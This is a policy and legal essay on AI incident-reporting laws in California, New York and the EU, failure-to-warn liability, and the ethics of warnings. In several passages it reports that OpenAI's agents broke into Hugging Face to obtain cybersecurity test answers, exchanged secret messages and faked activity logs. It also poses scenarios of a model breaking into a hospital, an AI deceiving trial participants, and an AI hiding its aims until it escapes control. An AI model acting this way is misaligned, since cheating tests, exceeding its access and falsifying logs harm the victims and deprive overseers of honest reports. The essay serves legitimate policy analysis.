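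The European Union's AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". Any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, is presumed to fall into this category. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for serious cybersecurity breaches, ten for deaths and 15 for most other serious harm. The duty began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers since August 2, 2026.

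| | Product safety, section 15(b) | Chemicals, section 8(e) | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Information suggesting a substantial hazard or an unreasonable risk of serious injury | Information suggesting a substantial risk to health or the environment | Four kinds of incident, three of which require actual harm | Same as California | Death, or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations |
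| Deadline | 24 hours, after up to ten working days of investigation | 30 days; 24 hours in an emergency | 15 days; 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if danger is imminent | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Recipient | Consumer Product Safety Commission | EPA | Office of Emergency Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | Office in the Department of Financial Services; another suitable authority if danger is imminent | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
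| Publicity | Usually none before a recall or other formal action | EPA publishes edited reports | Anonymized annual summary from 2027 | Anonymized annual summary from 2028 | No routine publication |
| Protection of secrets | Strong limits on releasing a company's report | Trade secrets protected, but usually not health and safety findings | Exempt from public records requests | Exempt from public records requests | Officials must keep trade secrets confidential |
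| Maximum penalty | $120,000 per violation, up to $17.15 million for a related series; prison for willful violations | About $50,000 per day; prison for willful violations | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation, for large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

A company with $50 billion in annual revenue could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion in Europe for conduct that would cost it at most $1 million per violation in California.

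### Reports, enforcement and preemption so far

California does not appear to have imposed a penalty under SB 53 as of early December 2026. The first annual summary of incidents is due on January 1, so the public can't yet tell whether any developer has filed a report. At a hearing on August 10, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law, according to Mission Local.

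Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claims OpenAI did not publish risk assessments it had committed to publishing, including for loss of control. If the claim is correct, OpenAI may have violated SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their own published safety frameworks. Separately, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of OpenAI in September over the intrusion into Hugging Face and subpoenaed the company at the start of October, according to Duball, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*.

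Federal law could still displace these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't override a state statute by itself. The law-firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* says New York's law is in tension with the administration's push for a single federal law. Congress does not appear to have passed one as of early December 2026. California and New York both let a developer comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting standard if the state has approved it.

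### What a developer would have to report

Suppose that in Scenario A, the developer's own trials show before release that its model helps amateurs make a dangerous virus. A law modeled on the chemical statute would require the developer to report this within 30 days. Neither American AI law treats this result as an incident. A large developer would have to publish a summary of its risk assessment when it released the model, but could remove details to protect trade secrets or public safety. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that SB 53 doesn't require companies to report a "specific and substantial danger" to the state, although it protects certain employees who do.

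If the attack then killed 60 people, California's 15-day deadline would start once the developer discovered its model's role. If it killed 20 and seriously injured nobody else, the developer could argue that no catastrophic risk had materialized, because the toll was below California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Under the European act, a single death can be enough to require a report. If the attacker used downloaded weights, the developer might never learn that its model was involved, and no deadline would start.

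In Scenario B, the attack on a power grid, the developer might have nothing to report under California law even if hundreds of people died, because the state's definition of catastrophic risk probably leaves out an attack that a person directs step by step. The developer would have to report the attack if the attacker had stolen the model's weights, because that is a separate kind of incident. In Europe, the developer would have to report the deaths however the attacker got the model, and the blackout itself would also count if the disruption was serious and irreversible.

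In Scenario C, an internal model breaks into a hospital's computers. If a patient is injured, both state laws require a report because the developer has lost control of the model. While patients are still in danger, the developer has 24 hours to tell an authority, which is far too slow if the hospital's machines fail within hours. The developer also needs to phone the hospital, which neither law requires.

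### A near miss at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 to find the answers to a cybersecurity test. Arnold and Llerena (2026), two lawyers at a legal research institute, explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* why the company may not have had to tell any American state. Nobody was injured, so only the provision on deception could apply. At that point the public didn't know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. Even if they had, reporting would have been mandatory only if the incident also showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest condition to meet.

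On August 10 an official from California's emergency office told legislators that the incident "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, published an investigation that found the agents had left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the message board they were using, and 700 joined the attack. The evidence of deception is much stronger than when Arnold and Llerena wrote, but a developer could still dispute that catastrophic risk had increased.

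Arnold and Llerena object to making greater risk a condition of reporting an incident, because officials often need the report to find out whether the incident shows greater risk. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capabilities, and serious security failures. Section 15(b)'s wording would have a similar effect, because it applies when a company's information suggests danger, even if no harm has occurred.

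The same problem arises when a company discovers a capability before anything goes wrong. Within a month of disclosing the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI announced that its upcoming model Astra had reached a threshold at which it might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, Fortune reported. The company also said it had paused some internal work until it had stronger security. This is probably the most useful kind of information a government could receive, since there is still time to prepare, but under SB 53 it might reach the state only in a periodic summary.

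OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion to the EU's AI Office. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, concludes that the act required this report but may not cover future incidents. The act generally exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market. One of the two models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already public, but an intrusion by an unreleased model alone might be exempt.

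Broad triggers have drawbacks, however. In 1991 the EPA offered reduced penalties to chemical companies that submitted overdue reports under section 8(e), and the companies sent in more than 10,000 reports. They had either misunderstood the vague standard or ignored it, and the agency then had to sort through the reports. AI laws could limit this problem by giving examples of reportable test results and letting an agency revise the examples. New York's office will have the power to write such rules.

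### What a regulator can do that the public can't

A competent regulator can often use information that would be useless to the public or dangerous to publish. In Scenario A, a developer could tell health officials which changes to a virus its model had suggested, so that they could check whether existing tests and vaccines would still work. Publishing the same details would give other attackers instructions. A confidential report also means the developer does not have to find and contact everyone at risk.

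Some regulators can act without the company's agreement. In April 2021 the Consumer Product Safety Commission warned families with small children to stop using Peloton's Tread+ treadmill, after one child died and others were injured. Peloton objected publicly, then recalled the machine less than three weeks later. A parent who heard about the danger could have put the treadmill away but couldn't have had it recalled.

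California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power over AI models. SB 53 lets it pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The list doesn't include private companies, so a DNA supplier that could stop an attack might not be warned. SB 53 also doesn't include summaries of risks from internal models among the documents the office may share, whereas New York's office will be able to share them with other government bodies. Arnold and Llerena want governments to be able to alert vulnerable companies directly.

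In November 2026 state officials proposed a much stronger system, with wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and authority to order the immediate shutdown of a model in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The legislature would have to enact most of these recommendations. OpenAI has also asked the state to strengthen SB 53, The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

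### When the regulator knows and nothing happens

An agency needs staff who can understand the reports it receives. SB 53 requires a report to include little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, criticizes the state laws for not specifying what investigation must follow or what evidence a company has to keep. An official could receive a report about escaped agents and still not know how hard the escape was or whether it could happen again. Embedded outside evaluators might help, but a state office can't count on them having access.

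Reports to a regulator can go unread and unpublished when nobody has time to use them, as happened at the EPA. In November 2021 *The Intercept* reported that the agency had received at least 1,240 reports of substantial risk from chemicals since the start of 2019 and had made only one public. Its sources inside the agency said that even EPA scientists often didn't see the reports. The EPA began publishing them again the next year, but until then companies had met their legal obligation to report without workers being any better informed.

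A regulator can also become too close to the companies it oversees. In a 2015 email that emerged in litigation over the weedkiller Roundup, a Monsanto executive wrote that an EPA official had said he should get a medal if he could "kill" another agency's review of the weedkiller's main ingredient. The email doesn't prove that the EPA's scientific conclusions were wrong, but people who can't see the evidence have little reason to trust an agency. The risk of capture is probably higher for AI than for most consumer products, because there are only a few frontier developers and many AI experts have worked for at least one of them.

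Secrecy makes these failures harder to detect. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public can't use records requests to obtain California's incident reports, and that even lawmakers may receive versions with trade secrets removed. The annual summary will not name companies. A better law would keep the dangerous details secret but require the agency to disclose promptly that an incident occurred, which company was involved and what the agency has done about it. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, but concludes that California needs to ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

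### Does telling a regulator end the duty to warn others?

Diana Levine, a musician from Vermont, went to a clinic in 2000 with a severe migraine. To treat her nausea, a clinician injected her with Phenergan, a drug made by Wyeth. The drug entered an artery and caused gangrene, and doctors had to amputate her right forearm. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved Phenergan's label, which included a warning about gangrene but no instruction to avoid the riskier injection method the clinician had used. A jury found the warning inadequate.

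In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld the verdict 6–3. Justice Stevens wrote that FDA rules allowed Wyeth to strengthen its label without waiting for permission, so it could have complied with both federal and state law. The manufacturer remained responsible for its label at all times. The FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs, and he thought lawsuits helped it by uncovering dangers and encouraging companies to disclose them.

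The Court allowed a company to defend itself by showing that the FDA would have rejected the stronger warning. In *Merck v. Albrecht* (2019), it said the company must show that it fully informed the FDA of the reasons for the warning and that the FDA refused it. A company that kept important evidence from the agency therefore can't use the agency's approval as a defense.

*Monsanto v. Durnell* had the opposite outcome. John Durnell developed non-Hodgkin lymphoma after spraying Roundup around his St. Louis neighborhood for about twenty years, and a jury awarded him $1.25 million because the label had no cancer warning. Hjelmaas's *SCOTUS Rules FIFRA Preempts State Failure-to-Warn Claims for Roundup Cancer Warnings* reports that the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 for Monsanto on June 25, 2026. Justices Jackson and Gorsuch dissented.

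The federal pesticide statute expressly forbids states from imposing labeling requirements "in addition to or different from" federal ones. Justice Kavanaugh reasoned that the EPA's approval of a particular label was itself a federal requirement, so a state jury could not demand a cancer warning that the EPA had not required, according to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026). The drug statute in *Levine* had no such clause for prescription drugs.

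Lawyers disagree about how broadly *Durnell* applies. Dechert expects its reasoning to extend to other products with similar statutes, including over-the-counter drugs and cosmetics. The alert *Supreme Court Reinforces EPA’s Primary Role in Pesticide Labeling* (2026) treats the decision as applying a clause specific to the pesticide law. Both readings depend on the words Congress chose, and no federal agency approves warnings for frontier models, so *Durnell* gives an AI developer little help today.

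By contrast, the state AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, each provide that their duties add to any others and don't limit existing rights or remedies. A developer that reported Scenario C to California on time could still be liable for failing to call the hospital. Its report would be some evidence of reasonable care, though a jury might also see it as proof of how much the developer knew. The Consumer Product Safety Act similarly preserves liability under state law for companies that comply with its rules.

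If Congress set up an agency to approve developers' safety documents and barred states from requiring anything different, *Durnell* would be a strong precedent against users who claimed that an approved document should have contained another warning. Congress should at least follow *Albrecht* and deny this protection to a developer that withheld relevant test results from the agency. The pesticide law's ban on differing state requirements covers only labeling and packaging. A similar ban for AI documents would probably not stop a hospital from suing a developer that saw its model break into the hospital's systems and didn't warn the hospital.

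## Does liability for failing to warn encourage companies to look for dangers?

A company can warn only of dangers it knows about, but its own test results can become evidence against it. If liability depended only on what a company knew, the safest way to avoid liability would be not to look for dangers. Most American courts try to prevent this by also holding a company responsible for dangers that reasonable testing would have revealed. But a victim still has to prove what a test the company never ran would have found, which may require running it.

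### Why chemical makers left their products untested

*Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products* (Wagner, 1997) argues that tort law rewards manufacturers for not knowing whether their chemicals are dangerous. To win a lawsuit, someone who develops cancer decades after exposure needs scientific research that links the chemical to the disease. If the manufacturer doesn't do that research, usually nobody else will, and the victim loses. A manufacturer that does test its product may produce evidence that can be used against it, and even an exemplary testing program doesn't reliably protect it from liability.

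Some of this ignorance is unavoidable, since scientists can't ethically feed suspected poisons to people. Wagner objects to the ignorance that a company could eliminate by spending money. One or two laboratory tests can suffice for a basic screening. Yet in 1984 the National Research Council, a scientific advisory body, found no toxicity data for about 80% of some 48,500 industrial chemicals on the market.

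The same study found no toxicity data for 38% of pesticides and pesticide ingredients and 25% of drugs and drug ingredients. The makers of all these products faced much the same tort law, but regulators generally required drugs and pesticides to be tested before sale. This suggests that requiring tests leads to more testing than the threat of lawsuits does, although drug companies also have commercial reasons to study what their products do in the body. Wagner gives other reasons why companies don't test: customers assume that products are safe, competitors can use the results for free, and managers have often left before anyone falls ill. Liability may therefore only add to a reluctance to test that would exist anyway.

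Ignorance should protect an AI developer less than it protected chemical companies. A developer measures many of its model's abilities to sell it, so it can't easily avoid learning that the model is good at virology. If the model hurts someone, a court could let the victim's experts test that same model within months. Ignorance protects a developer more where nobody has yet designed a convincing test, for example of whether a model behaves as well outside tests as it does during them.

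### What if companies have to publish what they find?

A law that makes companies disclose their findings can also discourage them from looking. The economists Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, built a mathematical model of this problem. It starts with no liability and works as follows:

- Each firm makes a different product and doesn't know how much harm it will cause. It can find out by paying for research, which costs some firms more than others.
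- If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers become suspicious of silent firms, but they can't tell a firm that is hiding something from one that never looked.
- If disclosure is mandatory, a firm has to publish bad results too. Research is then worth less to it, so fewer firms do any.
- Mandatory disclosure makes better use of the research that exists, while voluntary disclosure produces more research. Either can be better for society.

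Suppose a firm would earn $10 million if customers knew its product was safe, $2 million if they knew it was dangerous, and $5 million if they knew nobody had tested it. The two test results are equally likely. Under mandatory disclosure, a firm that tests earns $6 million on average, so the test is worth $1 million to it. Under voluntary disclosure, suspicion reduces a silent firm's profit to, say, $4 million. A firm that tests then earns either $10 million or $4 million, an average of $7 million, so the test is worth $3 million. A firm would pay for a $2 million test only if it could hide a bad result. (The figures are invented.)

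Adding negligence liability to the model changes nothing, because every firm makes its product as carefully as the law requires and so pays no damages. Under strict liability, customers know they will receive full compensation and stop caring about the risk, so mandatory disclosure makes no difference. A firm still has a reason to do research, because knowing the likely damages helps it set its price.

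The model fits Scenario A poorly because it assumes that only customers get hurt. An attacker's victims never chose the AI model that helped him, so their fears have little effect on its sales, and a developer gains less by publishing a reassuring result. That weakens the case for voluntary disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell also point out that if a government could perfectly control how much research firms did, it should make them disclose everything, since the requirement could no longer discourage research. They doubt that regulators know enough to control research well.

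### Does liability deter AI developers from investigating?

Ramakrishnan thinks liability for failing to warn can encourage companies to look for dangers, because a developer that investigates a danger can use its diligence as evidence of reasonable care. But records of the investigation may also help a victim prove that the model caused the harm, and may show that the company knew of the risk, which can lead to punitive damages. Developers may therefore be tempted not to investigate. Makers of cars and chemicals face the same temptation, but regulators can demand tests or reports from them. The AI laws in California and New York require large developers to publish safety frameworks, but mostly let them decide which tests to run. Ramakrishnan finds the temptation especially worrying in AI because society relies on the developers themselves to discover what their models can do.

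The argument relies on economic reasoning and experience with toxic products, not on data about AI companies. Those companies have a mixed record so far. Anthropic published the trial in which its model helped people plan how to acquire a biological weapon, even though plaintiffs could cite it in a lawsuit. OpenAI said nothing publicly about its agents' posts on a German wiki until outsiders found them. Neither case shows how much the fear of lawsuits influenced the company's decision.

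Liability could also influence how a company releases a model. A developer that hosts its model keeps logs that may prove the model helped an attacker, but it has no such record when people download the weights and run the model themselves. A company that cared only about avoiding proof would publish the weights, even though that is riskier. Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability makes this problem worse than negligence does, because under negligence the company has to worry that a jury will find the release careless.

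### Disasters that a company couldn't pay for

Ramakrishnan imagines a developer worth less than $1 trillion that can release a model in either of two ways. The safer way carries a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion in property damage. The other carries a 1% risk of causing $5 trillion in damage but is considerably more profitable if nothing goes wrong.

Suppose the developer is worth $800 billion. Under strict liability, it would lose everything in either disaster, so its expected loss is $8 billion whichever release it chooses. The riskier release raises the expected damage to other people from $10 billion to $50 billion, but the developer would pay none of the extra $40 billion, so it has no financial reason to choose the safer one.

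Under negligence, the developer might escape liability by being careful. Suppose that after a disaster, a jury would be 40% likely to find the safer release careless and 90% likely to find the riskier one so. The developer's expected loss is then $3.2 billion for the safer release and $7.2 billion for the riskier one, so it will choose the safer release unless the riskier one would earn at least $4 billion more. That $4 billion difference is a real incentive, but it is only a tenth of the $40 billion at stake for everyone else.

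Another of Ramakrishnan's examples shows how far this incentive can fall short. A developer worth $5 billion might cause $200 billion in damage, and can choose among three sets of safety measures. The last two columns of this table follow from those figures:

| Safety measures | Cost | Chance of disaster | Developer's expected loss under strict liability | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
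| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $200 million |

Under strict liability, the basic measures are the developer's cheapest option, at $60 million including its expected loss. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the developer a significant incentive to adopt the advanced or comprehensive measures. This is true of the advanced measures, which would cost $50 million in all if a jury agreed that the company had been careful. But a company that cared only about money would not spend $200 million on the comprehensive measures to avoid an expected loss of at most $100 million, even though those measures are by far the best for everyone else.

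A company that has already caused a disaster may take more risks before the case reaches judgment, hoping to earn enough to pay the damages and survive. Ramakrishnan fears that a developer in this position would race even faster to build superhuman AI.

### Weil's case for strict liability

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Gabriel Weil argues that courts should treat frontier AI development like blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. Under section 20 of the Restatement on physical and emotional harm, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. Anyone who carries out such an activity is strictly liable for the kind of harm that makes it dangerous.

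Under the strict liability that Weil favors, a victim would not have to prove that the developer was careless, that it should have foreseen the particular failure or that it failed to warn anyone. The developer could not escape liability by showing that it had followed the industry's best practices, which Weil thinks may be inadequate because AI safety is an unsolved technical problem. Henson (2024), in *I Am Become Death, the Destroyer of Worlds*, also favors strict liability, partly because AI's creators admit that they don't know what their technology is capable of.

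Weil recognizes that strict liability doesn't work for disasters a company couldn't pay for. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when an AI system does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have caused a catastrophe. In Weil's example, a system running a drug trial manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and also for the risk that a similar system might deceive people on a much larger scale.

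This could restore the incentive missing from the trillion-dollar example. If such near misses are 100 times as common as the disaster, the developer should expect one. A court could then set punitive damages at $10 billion for the safer release and $50 billion for the riskier one. The developer could pay either amount and would bear the full cost of the extra risk.

Punitive damages can cover less of the risk if near misses are rare. Weil calculates that with 1,000 near misses per catastrophe, punitive damages can cover harms up to 1,000 times the largest insurable amount, but with ten, only ten times that amount. An AI system that hid its aims until it could escape human control might produce no near misses. If near misses turn out to be unlikely, Weil would consider requiring government approval for models, as with drugs.

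The U.S. Constitution may be a bigger obstacle to Weil's proposal. In 2003 the Supreme Court said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will rarely be constitutional, so a near miss that did $1 million of damage could hardly support a $10 billion award. The proposal could also give companies a new reason to avoid assessing their risks, because a court would have to estimate how large a catastrophe the company had risked, and the best evidence might be the company's own risk assessment.

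### Where Weil and Ramakrishnan disagree

| | Weil | Ramakrishnan |
|---|---|---|
| Can negligence cover the decision to release a model? | Usually not, because courts look at precautions and not at whether the activity was worthwhile | Yes, because releasing something too dangerous can itself be careless |
| Is frontier AI in common usage? | No, because it takes enormous computing resources | It soon may be, as more companies build models with dangerous abilities |
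| Should a careful developer pay for harm done with a useful ability? | Yes, and the government can subsidize benefits that the developer doesn't capture | Generally not, because the developer might withhold abilities that help many people |
| Is it too hard to prove that better testing would have prevented the harm? | Yes, because models are so opaque | Often not, because courts relax the rules when carelessness is clear |
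| What about harm too large to pay for? | Punitive damages after near misses | Negligence, together with regulation before the harm |

Weil illustrates the first point with a driver who hits someone, where a court asks whether the driver was speeding or texting, not whether the trip was worth its risks. Ramakrishnan replies that judges tolerate ordinary driving because society does, and that no similar custom excuses releasing an AI system that nobody can control. In a 1951 English case about a woman hit by a cricket ball, Lord Reid wrote that nobody should play cricket on a ground that is too dangerous for it. Ramakrishnan has the better legal argument, though Weil is right to doubt that juries would often reject a whole product that millions of people use.

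Liability can lead developers to block useful abilities, and how much is lost depends on the ability. If a developer must pay whenever someone harms himself using its model's answer about the safe dose of a common medicine, it will train the model to refuse such questions too often. Blocking help with designing a virus loses much less, because few people need it. Finding software flaws is a harder case, because Project Glasswing's defenders needed the same ability that an attacker would.

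Weil's theory also fits some of the scenarios better than others. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to impose this kind of strict liability on companies that sell dangerous things, as opposed to people who use them. The Restatement's commentary takes this position on guns, because the danger lies in their improper use. This limit on sellers' liability would be a serious problem for the victims in Scenario A. The theory fits Scenario C better because the developer runs the dangerous system itself, much as a blasting company sets off its own explosives.

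### The Future of Life Institute's model bill

A legislature could impose strict liability without waiting for courts to accept Weil's theory. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a model bill for this purpose. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) summarizes its terms:

- It covers general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train and are powerful enough to cause catastrophic harm.
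- Catastrophic harm means at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries or $1 billion in property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. These totals can come from one event or build up over 12 months.
- Victims don't have to prove carelessness or a defect, and a developer can't defend itself by arguing that the model acted on its own.
- A developer that publishes a model's weights is strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from modified versions.
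- Victims and attorneys general can sue, and a developer can't use contracts to make its business customers pay instead.

The bill would help the victims in Scenario A if at least 100 people died, and those in Scenario B if the blackout was significant. The patients in Scenario C would probably have to rely on existing law unless the intrusion counted as significant disruption of critical infrastructure. For harms below these thresholds, existing claims such as negligence would still apply, and would still give companies an incentive to avoid learning about dangers.

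For published weights, the phrase "reasonably foreseeable" again raises the question of what a developer should have known. The institute's summary also does not mention compulsory insurance or extra damages after a near miss. The bill would therefore still give a company no reason to prefer a $1 trillion risk to a $5 trillion one if either loss would exceed its assets.

A 2025 Rhode Island bill would have avoided high thresholds by making developers liable for injuries to non-users if the model did something that would count as careless or intentional had a person done it. AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025), a commentary on that bill and others, objects that judges and state officials lack the expertise to set the rules. That objection also applies to negligence, perhaps more strongly, because a court must decide what a careful developer would have done.

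### Can insurers make developers investigate?

If a developer needed liability insurance, its insurer might demand tests before setting a price. The Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models* (2025), a set of comments on a California policy report, argues that insurance can create a market incentive to measure risk but probably won't work without liability. A company has little reason to buy insurance against damages it won't owe.

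In *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) doubt that insurers would do this well, because they have struggled with a similar problem in cybersecurity. Companies kept many attacks secret, so insurers had little data. A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, who doubled or tripled many premiums. Insurers mostly assess customers with questionnaires that miss important technical details, and they usually set premiums by revenue or industry, so a company that improves its security may not get a lower premium.

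Insurance can even make it harder to learn from an incident. Schwarcz and Wolff describe how insurers bring in lawyers early, partly to keep information out of later lawsuits. The lawyers sometimes don't want anyone to record which safeguards were in place, so insurers can't tell which ones work. Schwarcz and Wolff therefore prefer laws that require companies to report risks and incidents. Their comparison is strongest for rare catastrophes, which would leave insurers with even less data than cyberattacks do. They accept that insurers could price more common and visible harms, such as crashes of self-driving cars.

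Geistfeld points out in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* that broad strict liability would also cost victims money, because many people already have health insurance and would pay for overlapping coverage through higher prices. This cost matters more for everyday injuries than for an epidemic that could bankrupt the health insurers too.

### Penalties for not looking

Ramakrishnan suggests several laws that would give developers a financial reason to look for dangers. A developer that lost a tort suit would owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not hired competent, independent outsiders to investigate such risks periodically. After certain catastrophes, its officers and directors could be personally liable for failing to hire such investigators. A developer could face penalties for omitting a safety measure that a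 comparable company used, if the measure might have prevented the catastrophe.

Extra damages should work reasonably well when a company can afford to pay for the harm, but they add no deterrent if ordinary damages alone would bankrupt it. Personal liability is better in that case, because an executive who would lose a house may act more cautiously than a company that can't lose any more. All these penalties also depend on a victim winning a lawsuit, so a company that conceals a danger well enough may never pay them.

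Another option is to stop plaintiffs from using some safety research in court. A 2005 federal law lets hospitals report medical errors to safety organizations without making those reports available in malpractice suits. A similar rule for AI would remove one reason not to test, but it could deprive victims of their best evidence. A legislature could limit the damage by protecting only results that a developer had promptly given to a regulator and to the people who could act on them.

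Ramakrishnan doubts that changes to liability can fully overcome the incentive to stay ignorant. The law would have to require developers to investigate and reduce their risks, and give independent experts or officials the power to check that they do so before anyone is hurt. Wagner's figures on chemicals and drugs support this. If a rule required trials of biological misuse before a model's release, a developer could no longer avoid bad news by declining to run them. It could still run them badly, so the independent experts would need enough access to tell whether a trial could have found the danger.

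## Does a warning make it acceptable to impose the risk?

Suppose a developer investigates its model thoroughly, tells everyone what it found and releases the model anyway. If the model then contributes to a disaster, the developer might argue that people knew the risk. Whether that is a good defense is both a moral and a legal question. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon has given the most influential account of what a warning can justify.

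### Moving the hazardous waste

In Scanlon's example, town officials have to remove hazardous waste from an illegal dump near people's homes. If they leave it there, it will eventually seep into the water supply. Digging it up will release chemicals that can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people, though anyone who stays indoors and away from the site will be safe.

The officials choose a remote new site and put fences and warning signs around both the old site and the new one. They wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and work when few people are about. They also use newspapers, mailings, broadcasts and sound trucks to tell everyone to stay indoors.

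Two people still get hurt, whom the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve later named Walker and Curious. Walker never hears about the danger and goes for his usual walk. Curious hears the warnings, wonders what the work looks like, sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence.

In his 1986 lectures, *The Significance of Choice*, Scanlon considers the natural reaction that Walker was unlucky, while Curious gave up her right to complain when she climbed the fence. He calls this the forfeiture view and rejects it, both there and in chapter 6 of *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998).

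Scanlon starts instead from what he calls the value of choice, the reasons people have for wanting what happens to them to depend on their choices. A diner wants to order from the menu herself because she probably knows what she will enjoy. A husband picks an anniversary present himself, even if his wife would pick a better one, because the gift then expresses his feelings. Someone dining with more sophisticated friends may insist on ordering her own food because letting them order for her would make her look incompetent.

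Nobody wants the chance to breathe toxic dust for its own sake, so the choice to stay indoors is valuable only because it makes injury less likely. The fences and covered trucks also make injury less likely, so the warning is one protection among several. Scanlon thinks officials can justify a policy only if they can defend it to each person it affects on grounds that person couldn't reasonably reject. They can defend this one to Curious because they warned her, put up a fence and did the work carefully, which is as much as she could reasonably ask.

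To show that her decision to climb matters less than it seems, Scanlon imagines a man who hears the warning, forgets it and is exercising in his yard when the trucks pass. He never decided to take a risk, yet he has no more of a complaint than Curious does. (Voorhoeve objects that this doesn't refute the forfeiture view. A deliberate choice could be one way to lose a complaint, and carelessness another.)

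The example also shows that the officials owed people precautions as well as a warning. If they had put up signs and then hauled dry waste through town in open trucks at rush hour, people whose lungs were damaged could complain even if they had read every sign. A developer that frankly describes a dangerous ability but neglects safeguards is open to much the same complaint.

### What if officials know that someone will ignore the warning?

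Voorhoeve, in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility* (2008), turns the example into a choice between policies. The officials can predict how many people each policy will hurt, but not who they will be:

| Policy | What happens to Curious | What happens to Walker |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone: a standard warning reaches the whole town | She hears it, goes to look and gets incurable emphysema | He hears it and stays indoors |
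| Vivid Warning: a more frightening message reaches fewer people | She hears it and stays indoors | He never hears it and suffers equally severe harm |
| Low Emissions: a cover over the work makes the dust much less harmful, but the warning reaches fewer people | She hears it and stays indoors, since there is nothing to see | He never hears it and coughs for a week |

Most people would prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because Curious could have protected herself and Walker could not. Voorhoeve agrees, but argues that Scanlon can't explain this preference. If a warning is valuable only because it makes injury less likely, the standard warning had no value for Curious, because it made her go to the site.

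Scanlon answers that officials should judge a warning by what it does for people in general, because they can't investigate everyone's quirks. Voorhoeve replies that officials don't need to investigate individuals, because they know from similar cases that somebody will react as Curious does. Governments use the same kind of information when they put pictures of smoking-related disease on cigarette packs.

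Low Emissions is the more important case for AI. On the forfeiture view, Inform Everyone is better than Low Emissions because Walker could complain about his cough but Curious couldn't complain about her emphysema, which is hard to accept. Voorhoeve proposes judging an informed person's situation by her opportunities, including how strongly she is tempted to choose badly, and an uninformed person's situation by what happens to him. An avoidable harm then counts for less than an unavoidable one, but it still counts, and a severe one can outweigh a cough.

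A developer that hosts its own model can often predict how many users will be harmed despite a warning. If its logs show that 2% of users lose work after clicking past a warning that a coding agent may delete files, the developer knows roughly how many people will do the same next month. It can't dismiss those losses just because every user saw the warning.

Stemplowska, in *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, goes further than Voorhoeve and argues that if Walker has a complaint, Curious has one too. People like Curious exist. In February 2010, when Australian broadcasters warned of a tsunami arriving from Chile, hundreds of people stood on Sydney's beaches to wait for it, and some swam out toward it. Stemplowska compares giving a warning to people who will predictably ignore it to showing a two-year-old a poisoned biscuit and telling her not to eat it. The comparison is too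 strong for most adults, who can understand a reason and act on it, but it fits some chatbot users, such as children or people having a psychotic episode.

Stemplowska also explains that on Scanlon's view, someone with no complaint about being injured may still have a claim to help. Curious could be responsible for her own emphysema and still be entitled to treatment. Similarly, a good warning might settle whether a developer wronged a user, but not who should pay for the user's care.

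### When a warning shifts responsibility

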